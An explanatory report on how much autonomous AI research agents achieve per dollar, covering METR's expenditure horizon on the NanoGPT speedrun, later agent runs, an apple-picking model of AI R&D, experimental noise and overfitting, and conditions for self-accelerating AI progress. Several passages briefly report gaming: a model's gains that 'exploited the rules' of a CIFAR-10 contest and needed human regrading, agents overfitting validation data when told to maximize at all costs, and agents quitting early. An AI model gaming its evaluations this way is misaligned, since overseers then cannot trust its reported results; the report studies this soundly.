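METR calls the estimate highly uncertain. The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone could put the estimate anywhere from $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The judge also did poorly at ranking the six records. It estimated about seven hours of work for record 46 because the final edit was small, but the contributor reported 40.

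The cost could be higher still, because the estimate leaves out some work. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation over the year, separate from the work on any particular record. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the average record in the interviews took. The estimate also leaves out the researchers who wrote the papers that contestants drew on, and people who tried to set a record and failed. Computing adds little by comparison, since the same contributor spent about $3,000 on it in total, or $170 per record.

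The cost of a 1% gain seems to have stayed flat while the contest's best time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Most theories of research predict that it should rise as the easy ideas run out. METR uses a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which efficiency A grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = R·A^(−β)

where R is research effort and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each time efficiency doubles, the effort needed for the next 1% is multiplied by 2^β. It would have doubled if β were 1. Since it barely changed, β is close to 0 over this range. At a constant $2,500 per 1%, cutting the training time in half takes 69 successive improvements and costs about $170,000.

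The two contributors also felt that improvements had not become more or less expensive, since remaining ideas were harder to find but their own tools and intuition had improved. The judge's estimates showed no trend over time, but this supports a flat cost less than it seems to, because the estimates were also unrelated to the size of the gain and only weakly related to the hours that contributors reported. Estimates that mostly scatter around a constant would show no trend even if the real effort had risen. METR doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range, and before January 2025, when contestants were importing known techniques, a 1% improvement cost only about $200.

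### The expenditure horizon

METR used the price of human progress to calculate how much an agent's progress is worth. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and human experts achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent achieves more than the experts on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR plots the agent's gain against its total spending on model use and GPU time, and draws a straight line for people that rises by 1% for every $2,500. The horizon is the point where the agent's curve drops below the line. For example, an agent that has gained 1.32% after spending $3,300 is on the line, because 3,300/2,500 = 1.32.

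In July 2026, METR reported runs by six models. All the runs started from record 78, a March 2026 program that trains the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Agents often declare themselves finished early, so the software prompted them to continue. Experiments took 70–90% of the money in most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran them wastefully. It doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, because the agents' gains had mostly leveled off and the level they reached largely determines where the lines cross.

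Noise had inflated the agents' best-so-far scores, so METR ran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 more times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gives them a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. These gains are as large as those from one or two typical human records. At METR's rate, spending $10,000 on people would have made training about 4% faster.

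METR also asked the contest's maintainer which changes the project could use. The table lists the main ones, with gains estimated during the runs. These estimates add up to more than the gains METR confirmed afterwards.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shortened the schedule and gave its last stage a larger share | 0.6–0.8% | Usable, good |
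| Opus 4.8 | Shortened the attention window in the last stage | 0.6% | Usable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Kept training past the end of the schedule until the loss hit the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaged the output layer's weights over recent steps | 0.5% | Usable, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Stopped updating some large layers just before the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |
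| GPT-5.5 | Rewrote the code that loads the training data | 0.4% | Usable, good |

The maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but those ideas account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The usable gains are therefore roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer's favorite was the new data loader, which GPT-5.5 found by examining how long each training step took. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs" that would do little for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly different combinations of the same few settings.

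These runs started from record 78, which already contained improvements by AI systems, so some of the easiest gains for an agent were gone. An older starting point could make gains easier, because the models' training data may have included later records. In earlier runs that began at record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had found later. METR left those runs out of its results. When it asked the models about records after number 78, none of them could identify any.

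The assumed cost of human work matters even more. The table shows METR's horizons under three assumptions about that cost. The percentages in brackets are the gains at which the curves cross, calculated by dividing each horizon by the cost of a 1% gain.

| Human cost of 1% | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
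| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR argues that the gain at the crossing point should be more stable than the horizon, and it is in the two lower rows. But in the top row, people overtake the agents before the agents have found their main improvements, and the order of the two models reverses. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit, so it is presumably based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more.

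The horizon also applies only to agents that work alone. An engineer who uses an agent well should do better than either would alone, although METR cites an earlier experiment in which AI assistance made people slower. METR has not measured how engineers perform with agents on the speedrun.

### Runs with later models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published 153 runs by 18 models, including these three, in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The runs used another track of the speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, however long each step takes.

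Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry, which the contest had not yet accepted, needed 2,600. The last column shows how much of this 690-step gap the agent closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run (days) | Gap closed |
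|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

The two models that did best in METR's test are well behind Fable 5 here. Fable 5 also made half its progress after the first day, so a short test would have missed much of its ability. The exact ranking is less reliable. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point, more than the 35 steps that separated Fable 5 from Opus 5.

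Most models found similar ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad result or after a crash their own code had caused. Stronger models repeated borderline trials, returned to failed ideas when the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. When single changes stopped working, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together.

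These runs show how much human progress an agent can reproduce without help, which is easier than going beyond it. None produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones. Prime Intellect gives no human cost for this track, so nobody can convert the results into expenditure horizons.

There is less evidence from the frontier. Wang (2026) reported in June that a system from the company Recursive had cut the record on METR's track from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That 3% gain is twice the best gain in METR's runs and worth about $7,500 of human work at METR's rate. Without knowing the cost of the run or the amount of human help, we can't say whether the agent was cheaper.

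Fable 5's generation also did better in a different contest, which was to train a classifier of small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset as fast as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* gave several models 100 million tokens each to beat a record of 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed, while Fable reached 1.828 seconds, a 7.6% reduction. But some of its apparent improvements exploited the rules, and people had to regrade its work extensively, so a fair comparison of costs would have to include their time.

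*Athanor* (2026) compared agents with a company's finished product. Four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. They raised a small Qwen3 model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, while the version post-trained by Qwen's developers scored 66.5. On a second set of tasks held back from the agents, the agents' version scored 48.2 and the developers' version 47.9. The agents combined known methods and knew which kinds of tasks would count, whereas the developers presumably had to serve a wider range of uses. Still, $12,000 would pay for only 80 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage.

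### The apple-picking model

Running an agent with a horizon of $3,300 twice will probably not replace $6,600 of human work, because the second run has fewer easy improvements left to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn this idea into a model. The possible improvements to a program are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the lowest ones, a share λ of the total. After a laboratory has spent x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples still on the tree is

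λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here r_H and r_A are the rates, per unit of money spent, at which people and agents find the apples within their reach. The first term is for the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is for the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose that an agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do, so λ = 0.3, r_A = 10 and r_H = 1. At the start, a small sum spent on the agent finds three times as much as the same sum spent on people (0.3 × 10 = 3). This advantage shrinks as the low apples run out. The two returns become equal when spending on the agent reaches

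x_A = (1/r_A)·ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H)] = (1/10)·ln(2.7/0.7) ≈ 0.135

The laboratory should therefore spend the first 0.135 units on the agent and the rest on people. The table shows the share of all apples found under this plan and two simpler ones.

| Total spending | Agent only | People only | Agent up to 0.135, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.135 | 22% | 13% | 22% |
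| 0.34 | 29% | 29% | 37% |
| 1 | 30% | 63% | 67% |
| 2 | 30% | 86% | 88% |

The curves for the agent and for people cross at 0.34 units, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. The laboratory should have switched to people long before spending that much, so the horizon overstates how much money is worth spending on an agent. METR also describes a second measure, the cost saving. People would need 0.25 units to find the 22% that the agent finds for 0.135, so the agent saves about 0.12 units. METR considers this saving closer to the agent's economic value but harder to estimate from noisy data.

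The agent saves this money only once. After the switch, each unit spent on people removes the same fraction of the remaining apples as it would have without the agent, so progress continues at the old rate from a better position. Under this model, each new generation of agents therefore produces a jump, followed by a return to the human pace. In most models of self-accelerating research, by contrast, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. If a new agent could reach 50% of the apples on an untouched tree, the best switching point would move from 0.135 to 0.22 units and the saving would triple to 0.37.

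Cunningham and Shetty do not expect to see clean jumps in practice, because developers release new AI models every few months and keep improving the software around them, and because people also use agents as assistants. A human discovery can also let an agent find new improvements, an effect that Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out.

An experiment in May 2026 illustrates that last effect. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on the optimizer track for two weeks, with access to other people's entries. They ran about 10,000 trials and used 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. But when instructed to come up with original ideas, neither agent could improve on its starting program. They made progress again once they could build on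 other people's work. One important ingredient, a modified version of Muon, came from a contestant's recent submission. The Claude agent read that submission only because a restart made it look for new entries.

This is roughly what one would expect if agents make the easy improvements and then stall until people's work brings harder ones within reach. It is not a clean test, because people intervened about 100 times and the Claude agent often stopped working on its own. By August, several newer models had made large gains without reading anyone's entries, although they had an easier starting point. Agents' ability to find improvements can evidently grow quickly between model generations.

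The model has other simplifications. It treats thinking as the only constraint, while real research also needs scarce computing for experiments. It assumes that finding one apple gives no clue to where the next one is, but people can direct their search, and so can agents that learn from their trials. It also defines a low apple only as one that the agent can pick, so unless someone can estimate λ in advance, the model can explain why an agent stalled but not predict when it will. METR's curves may not have a firm ceiling, since newer AI models' gains kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, even when spending reached thousands of dollars.

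Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of what an agent could achieve in early 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work. METR's later measurements suggest less. At 16 hours of professional work per 1% improvement, the 1% and 1.5% gains on the speedrun equal only 16 to 24 hours, perhaps because earlier AI systems had already worked on the same program.

Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well where they can test ideas cheaply, such as writing better prompts, and worse in large-scale pretraining, where tests are slow and expensive. The speedrun has a clear score and trains a model in under two minutes, so it probably favors agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, also covers work without such a score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue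 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still improved exponentially on tasks that software can check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the proposals useful.

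## Limits set by the time, cost and noise of experiments

Most research has slower, costlier or noisier tests than the NanoGPT speedrun, and a better agent does not automatically improve them.

### Fast design and slow tests

Suppose a laboratory spends two days designing each experiment and five days running it. An agent that designs 100 times faster cuts the two days to half an hour, but the cycle still takes just over five days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and first described computers with many processors. If one stage takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

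S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 1.4 for this laboratory.

| Change | Design (days) | Test (days) | Speedup of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Design 100 times faster | 0.02 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Tests twice as fast | 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Both | 0.02 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a survey of 31 PhD students on how they divide their time in computer systems research. They spent 21.5% of it designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. If design took no time, their research would be 1.3 times as fast, and if evaluation took no time either, it would be 1.7 times as fast. Faster design would help less in autoresearch. In SkyPilot's account, an agent with one GPU ran about ten trials an hour, and training took five of the six minutes each trial lasted. An agent that needed no time to think would run only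 20% more trials.

The formula assumes that the stages run in sequence and that the amount of work is fixed. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the law to chip design, notes that real workflows are not serial and that agents may also speed up debugging and verification. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) counters with Gustafson's law (1988), under which people use extra capacity to do more work in the same time. A laboratory with an instant designer could compare thousands of candidates by computer before each test. If this cut the number of tests to a sixth, the campaign would take about an eighth of the time, and most of that gain would come from choosing better tests.

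### What batches recover and what they lose

A laboratory that cannot shorten its tests can run many at once. Honegumi's *Single vs. Batch Optimization* gives the example of microplates, on which chemists test tens to hundreds of mixtures at the same time. But no design in a batch can be based on the results of the others.

Parallel testing helps least when each result is very useful for choosing the next test. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a catalyst breaks down, which could be anywhere in a 160 °C range. Testing the midpoint halves the range, so four tests in a row narrow it to 10 °C. A batch of 15 evenly spaced tests does the same in one cycle, so it is four times as fast but uses almost four times as many tests. A batch of 255 would be only eight times as fast as testing one temperature at a time. Random search ignores earlier results, so running 15 tests in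 parallel makes it 15 times as fast.

Choosing a batch is also harder than choosing one experiment. The designs with the highest acquisition scores are often near-copies of one another. A Gaussian process can partly avoid this because its formula for uncertainty doesn't use the measured results. Before anyone runs the first design, the model can calculate how much that experiment will reduce nearby uncertainty and place the second design elsewhere, although it can't determine whether the first result will be good.

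Laboratories with several stations can keep their equipment busy by starting new experiments before earlier ones have finished, but *Search Strategies for Self-Driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments* (2023) notes that this is known to make Bayesian optimization perform worse. The stations may also suit different batch sizes. The laboratory in *Autonomous Organic Synthesis for Redox Flow Batteries via Flexible Batch Bayesian Optimization* had to vary its batch size because it mixed and heated its samples in separate steps.

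### More measurements from each experiment

Another remedy is to take measurements while a laboratory would normally be waiting. In a flow reactor, chemicals react as they move through a heated channel. For a ten-minute reaction, a conventional robotic laboratory waits 20 to 30 minutes before taking one measurement, according to AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs*.

In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues (2025) gradually slowed the flow and measured continuously while making quantum dots, whose color depends on how they are made. Successive portions of liquid reacted for different times, so one run covered the whole range from 1 to 8.5 minutes. The table compares the time and volume used by 15 such runs with those calculated for separate experiments at the same 234 conditions.

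| | Continuous runs | Separate experiments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 hours | 74 hours | 12.3 |
| Liquid | 67 mL | 1,046 mL | 15.6 |

Only the reaction time changed within a run, so the 234 conditions cover just 15 combinations of temperatures and ingredients, and the laboratory did not learn 12 times as much about every variable. One continuous run takes about as long as one ordinary experiment with a medium reaction time. A laboratory that already knew the best reaction time and wanted to vary only the temperature would therefore gain nothing from continuous runs.

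The method is also somewhat less accurate. In 21 comparisons, the wavelength from a continuous run typically differed by 4.1 nanometers from the wavelength in an ordinary experiment under the same conditions. Nine repeats of one ordinary experiment had a standard deviation of 1.2 nanometers.

After this training, the loop searched for dots of four target colors, with ten ordinary experiments for each. The first attempts missed their targets by 1.6 to 4.3 nanometers, while the closest of the next nine came within one nanometer every time. These results are less favorable than the account in NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), which reports that the loop identified the best candidates on its very first try. Some of the improvement after the first attempts could be luck, since the results of identical experiments differ by more than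 a nanometer.

### Lucky results

Among 100 changes that have no effect, the best-scoring one appears on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the starting design. The standard deviation across Karpathy's seven identical training runs was about 0.005, so the best of 100 such changes would seem to raise the GPT-2 test score from 0.257 to 0.270.

Averaging eight runs of each edit divides the noise by √8, or 2.8. The luckiest edit then appears better by only 0.9 of the original standard deviation, but the loop needs 800 runs instead of 100. Running every edit once and then repeating only the ten best eight times takes only 180 runs. The final comparison should exclude the first scores of those ten, because they were selected partly for luck.

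Small improvements make repeats expensive. If one run has noise σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ·√(2/n). For a true gain δ to be twice that error, both versions need

n = 8·(σ/δ)²

It takes eight runs of each version to confirm a gain as large as the noise, 32 to confirm one half as large, and 800 to confirm one a tenth as large. A loop that is running out of large improvements therefore needs four times as many runs each time its gains halve. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, 2026) describes this problem in training a small language model. One change lowered the loss from 3.692 to 3.678, and even the best change lowered it by only 2%, so all the gains might have been noise. In METR's speedrun test, two models' apparent gains disappeared when the runs were repeated.

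A strict acceptance rule can reject real improvements. A loop that requires an apparent gain of 2.5 standard deviations rejects most lucky edits, but it also rejects an edit with a true gain of one standard deviation 93% of the time.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how much of a winning design's lead is luck. If the measured scores in one round have a standard deviation σ, and real differences account for a share h² of their variance, the winner's lead is overstated by

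(1 − h²)·σ·κ

where κ is the average maximum of that many standard normal draws, 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The table applies this to four candidates whose true scores have a standard deviation of two points. The noise figures are realistic for tests with 16 and 256 questions.

| Test questions | Noise (points) | Winner's apparent lead over the average candidate | Real part | Luck |
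|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the loop kept the best of four rewrites if it beat the current instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements. When the loop reused the same 16 test questions in every round, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

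It is less clear how much the noise slowed real progress. Larger tests led to better instructions for classifying questions but not for solving math problems, and over whole runs, none of the stricter acceptance rules did better than simply keeping any edit that scored higher. One possible reason is that a current design with a luckily high score is hard to beat, so the simple rule also rejects later useless edits. To report gains honestly, Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and latest versions on questions that the loop never uses for selection. With 64 such questions, the estimated gain is right on average, but a single estimate is typically off by about six points.

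### Small versions of the real test

Loops often test designs on small, cheap versions of the real problem. Suppose a full-scale test costs as much as 100 small ones. The full-scale test measures a change's true gain exactly, while small-test results have a correlation of 0.5 with that gain. The table shows the average true gain of the best-scoring change, in standard deviations of the true gains.

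| Budget (small tests) | Full-scale tests only | Small tests only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 (1 test) | 1.3 (100 tests) |
| 1,000 | 1.5 (10 tests) | 1.6 (1,000 tests) |
| 10,000 | 2.5 (100 tests) | 1.9 (10,000 tests) |

On a small budget, small, imperfect tests of many changes work better than perfect, full-scale tests of a few. As the budget grows, a search that uses only small tests gets better at finding changes that suit the small test. Combining the two kinds of test works better than using either alone. With a budget of 10,000, the loop could use half for 5,000 small tests and half for full-scale tests of the best 50 changes, for a gain of about 3.3.

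Karpathy's autoresearch improvements carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, but one change of scale within the same model family doesn't show that such gains generally carry over.

A gain found at small scale may not carry over to a larger scale, even without measurement error. Suppose the error of design A falls with computing power C as 10·C^(−0.10), and that of design B as 12·C^(−0.13). At C = 10, A has an error of 7.9 and B has 8.9, so the loop rejects B. The curves cross near C = 440, and at C = 10,000 B is ahead, with 3.6 against 4.0. A test at one small size can't reveal this, so experimenters have to test several sizes and estimate how quickly each design improves.

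### Choosing which experiments to buy

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a large model's performance from smaller training runs. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can choose the experiments needed to find one. In the passive version, the agent receives all the results of past small experiments and writes a formula. In the active version, it sees only a list of experiments and their prices, buys results in batches, and decides when to stop. Both versions score the formula by its R² on hidden, larger experiments. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average result, and a negative value means worse than that.

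Eight agent systems tried 30 tasks three times in each version. The table shows the medians for five of them.

| Model | R² with all results | R² when buying results | Share of full cost spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.51 | 35% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.74 | 0.35 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 18% |

The agents' prediction errors were typically 1.5 to 4.7 times as large when they had to buy the data as when they were given all of it. The share of runs that predicted no better than the average, or failed to produce a score, rose from 11% to 32%. Runs that bought all the data did about as well as runs that were given it, so buying in stages did not itself make the results worse. The agents had no budget limit and spending did not lower their score, although they knew that Meng and colleagues would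 report how much they spent.

Agents favored experiments that used little of their budget, and some of these left out conditions that mattered later. In one run, Hy4-Preview obtained 51 results, but none covered two batch sizes combined with a learning rate that appeared in the hidden tests, and its R² was −83. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict the errors of 22 groups of image models. It studied the shape of the curve in four groups whose experiments used little budget, obtained only two early points in each of 14 others, and assumed that all the curves had the same exponent. Those 14 groups accounted for 96% of its squared error. It could have tested the assumption with a few larger experiments in them.

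Meng and colleagues also fitted one fixed formula to data chosen by simple rules. At 2% of the full cost, choosing the cheapest experiments in every group gave an R² of −1.46, while choosing experiments across each group's range of costs gave an R² of about zero. Neither fit is useful, but the difference shows how much a formula's accuracy depends on having data from more than one scale.

The best system spent only 4%, so more spending does not guarantee better predictions. The benchmark probably makes the task look harder than usual, because it includes only cases where a standard formula predicts poorly. The ranking is also rough, because three attempts at the same task gave both positive and negative R² values on 20% to 47% of tasks, depending on the system.

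### Information per unit of cost

An experiment can be worth its price even if it produces no record. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes a measure for chemical laboratories that gives credit for this:

RoE = ΔI / C

ΔI is the information gained, for example the average fall in the variance of the model's predictions. C is the time, chemicals, money or computing used. A failed reaction adds to ΔI if it reduces uncertainty about where reactions work.

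In the earlier temperature example, every predicted yield starts with a variance of 100. An experiment at 80 °C lowers the average variance across 80, 90, 100 and 110 °C by 35, and one at 95 °C lowers it by 44, whatever yields they produce. If the experiments cost $20 and $40, the one at 80 °C is the better buy because it lowers the average variance by 1.7 per dollar, compared with 1.1 for the one at 95 °C.

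The ranking reverses if the laboratory needs a prediction only for 110 °C. The 80 °C experiment then barely lowers the relevant variance, while the 95 °C experiment lowers it by about 11. An agent that measured its information gain only on small training runs could make the same mistake as the agents in *SLDBench v2*, because cheap experiments would seem to provide a lot of information for their cost. The measure is also reliable only if the model's uncertainty is realistic. An overconfident model will show a large fall in uncertainty whether or not its predictions have improved, so *Return on Experiment* requires laboratories to report how well calibrated their models are.

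### Gains that fit the test

A loop improves whatever its score measures, including accidental features of the evaluation. In *MLE-bench*, agents enter machine-learning competitions and can check their work on validation data before a final test. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. So the agents had often already produced a better submission than the one they chose.

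Automated loops can improve models without overfitting, however. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents improved models on eight datasets. A second agent then summarized each winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a third had to reproduce the strategy from only that summary and the training data. A summary that short can hold a recipe, such as an optimizer type and a batch size, but hardly any accidental details of the validation data. The new models largely matched the originals. For one language model, even 16 tokens were enough.

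The agents also did as well or better when they learned only whether each model beat the previous best, instead of seeing its full score. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, only about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to the seventh improvement. Bertran and colleagues show that, for a validation set of 5,000 examples, this small number keeps the gap between measured and true accuracy below 4.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

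The agents still overfit when they had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs. Their validation results were more than 10% better than the true ones at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those advantages disappeared when another agent worked from a short summary. Validation set size probably explains much of the difference from Hu and Tang's results, since these sets had at least 5,000 examples and Hu and Tang's had at most 256.

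A large test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an account of an autoresearch system in practical use, the agent never checked whether its metric was the right one. Reporting several metrics, explaining why each mattered and having people check between runs reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The best result came after humans decided to have the system represent behavior as well as content.

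### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when nobody supplies a metric. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tabular data was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs.

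The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments, but made no substantial progress on either question. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, although they found the initial ideas reasonable and a few minor results interesting.

Poor use of experiments was a large part of the failure. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the tests showed no effect. A weak test can hide a real effect as easily as it can create a false one, so this error is the reverse of the winner's curse. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days arguing that no good method existed. Both ended with more than half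 of their model budget unspent.

The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts as a substitute for a score. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, except that this agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

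Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The original researchers had worked for months, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They could not test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much the development of leading AI systems depends on open-ended questions like these, and how much it depends on improving well-defined scores.

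## Whether better AI makes later improvement faster

A better language model can run the next round of the research that produced it, whereas a better catalyst or processor design leaves its research loop unchanged. Each improvement to the model may therefore speed up the next, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger.

### The condition for acceleration

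Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, and let R be the amount of research effort. Economists often assume that efficiency grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

where c is a constant. This is the equation that METR used for the NanoGPT speedrun, with one addition, the exponent λ. It measures how much additional effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. As before, a higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly.

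While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it. Doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = k·A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates only if r is above 1.

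Under this equation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | r = 1.5 (λ = 0.75) | r = 1 (λ = 0.5) | r = 0.7 (λ = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.1 | 12 | 13.3 |
| Fifth | 6.0 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Tenth | 2.5 | 12 | 30.6 |
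| All ten together | 62 | 120 | 200 |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 75 months. That is impossible, so something the equation leaves out, such as a limit on software efficiency, would have to stop the growth first.

Progress can be fast even when the value is below 1. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress in the right-hand case would become 10^0.35, or 2.2, times as fast. It would then slow down, returning to its old pace after almost eight doublings of efficiency. Davidson (2026) similarly says in *Updates from METR report* that automating AI research would make progress much faster, even if progress never accelerated afterwards.

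The equation also assumes that people are no longer needed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period when they still are. In this model, better technology lets each chip do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so the human ones limit overall progress. In the strictest case, which follows Amdahl's law, if people still have to do a tenth of the work, the speedup cannot exceed a factor of ten. Automating half of the remaining human tasks would double that limit, while making AI cheaper would not raise it.

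### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is from historical growth rates. If research effort grows steadily for long enough, efficiency's growth rate settles at the level where the extra effort just makes up for the extra difficulty. Efficiency then grows r times as fast as effort, so r is efficiency's growth rate divided by effort's.

The best-known evidence that difficulty rises comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This shows that β is above zero, but it does not rule out acceleration. Over the four decades studied, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which gives an r of about 5. The same method applied to the whole US economy gives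 an r of about a third. Chip research had a high r but did not run away, because chips did not do the research, so research effort did not rise in proportion to chip performance.

Estimates for software lie closer to 1. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the equation to several records of research. They found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is public. Estimates for some other kinds of software are above 1, with wide margins of error.

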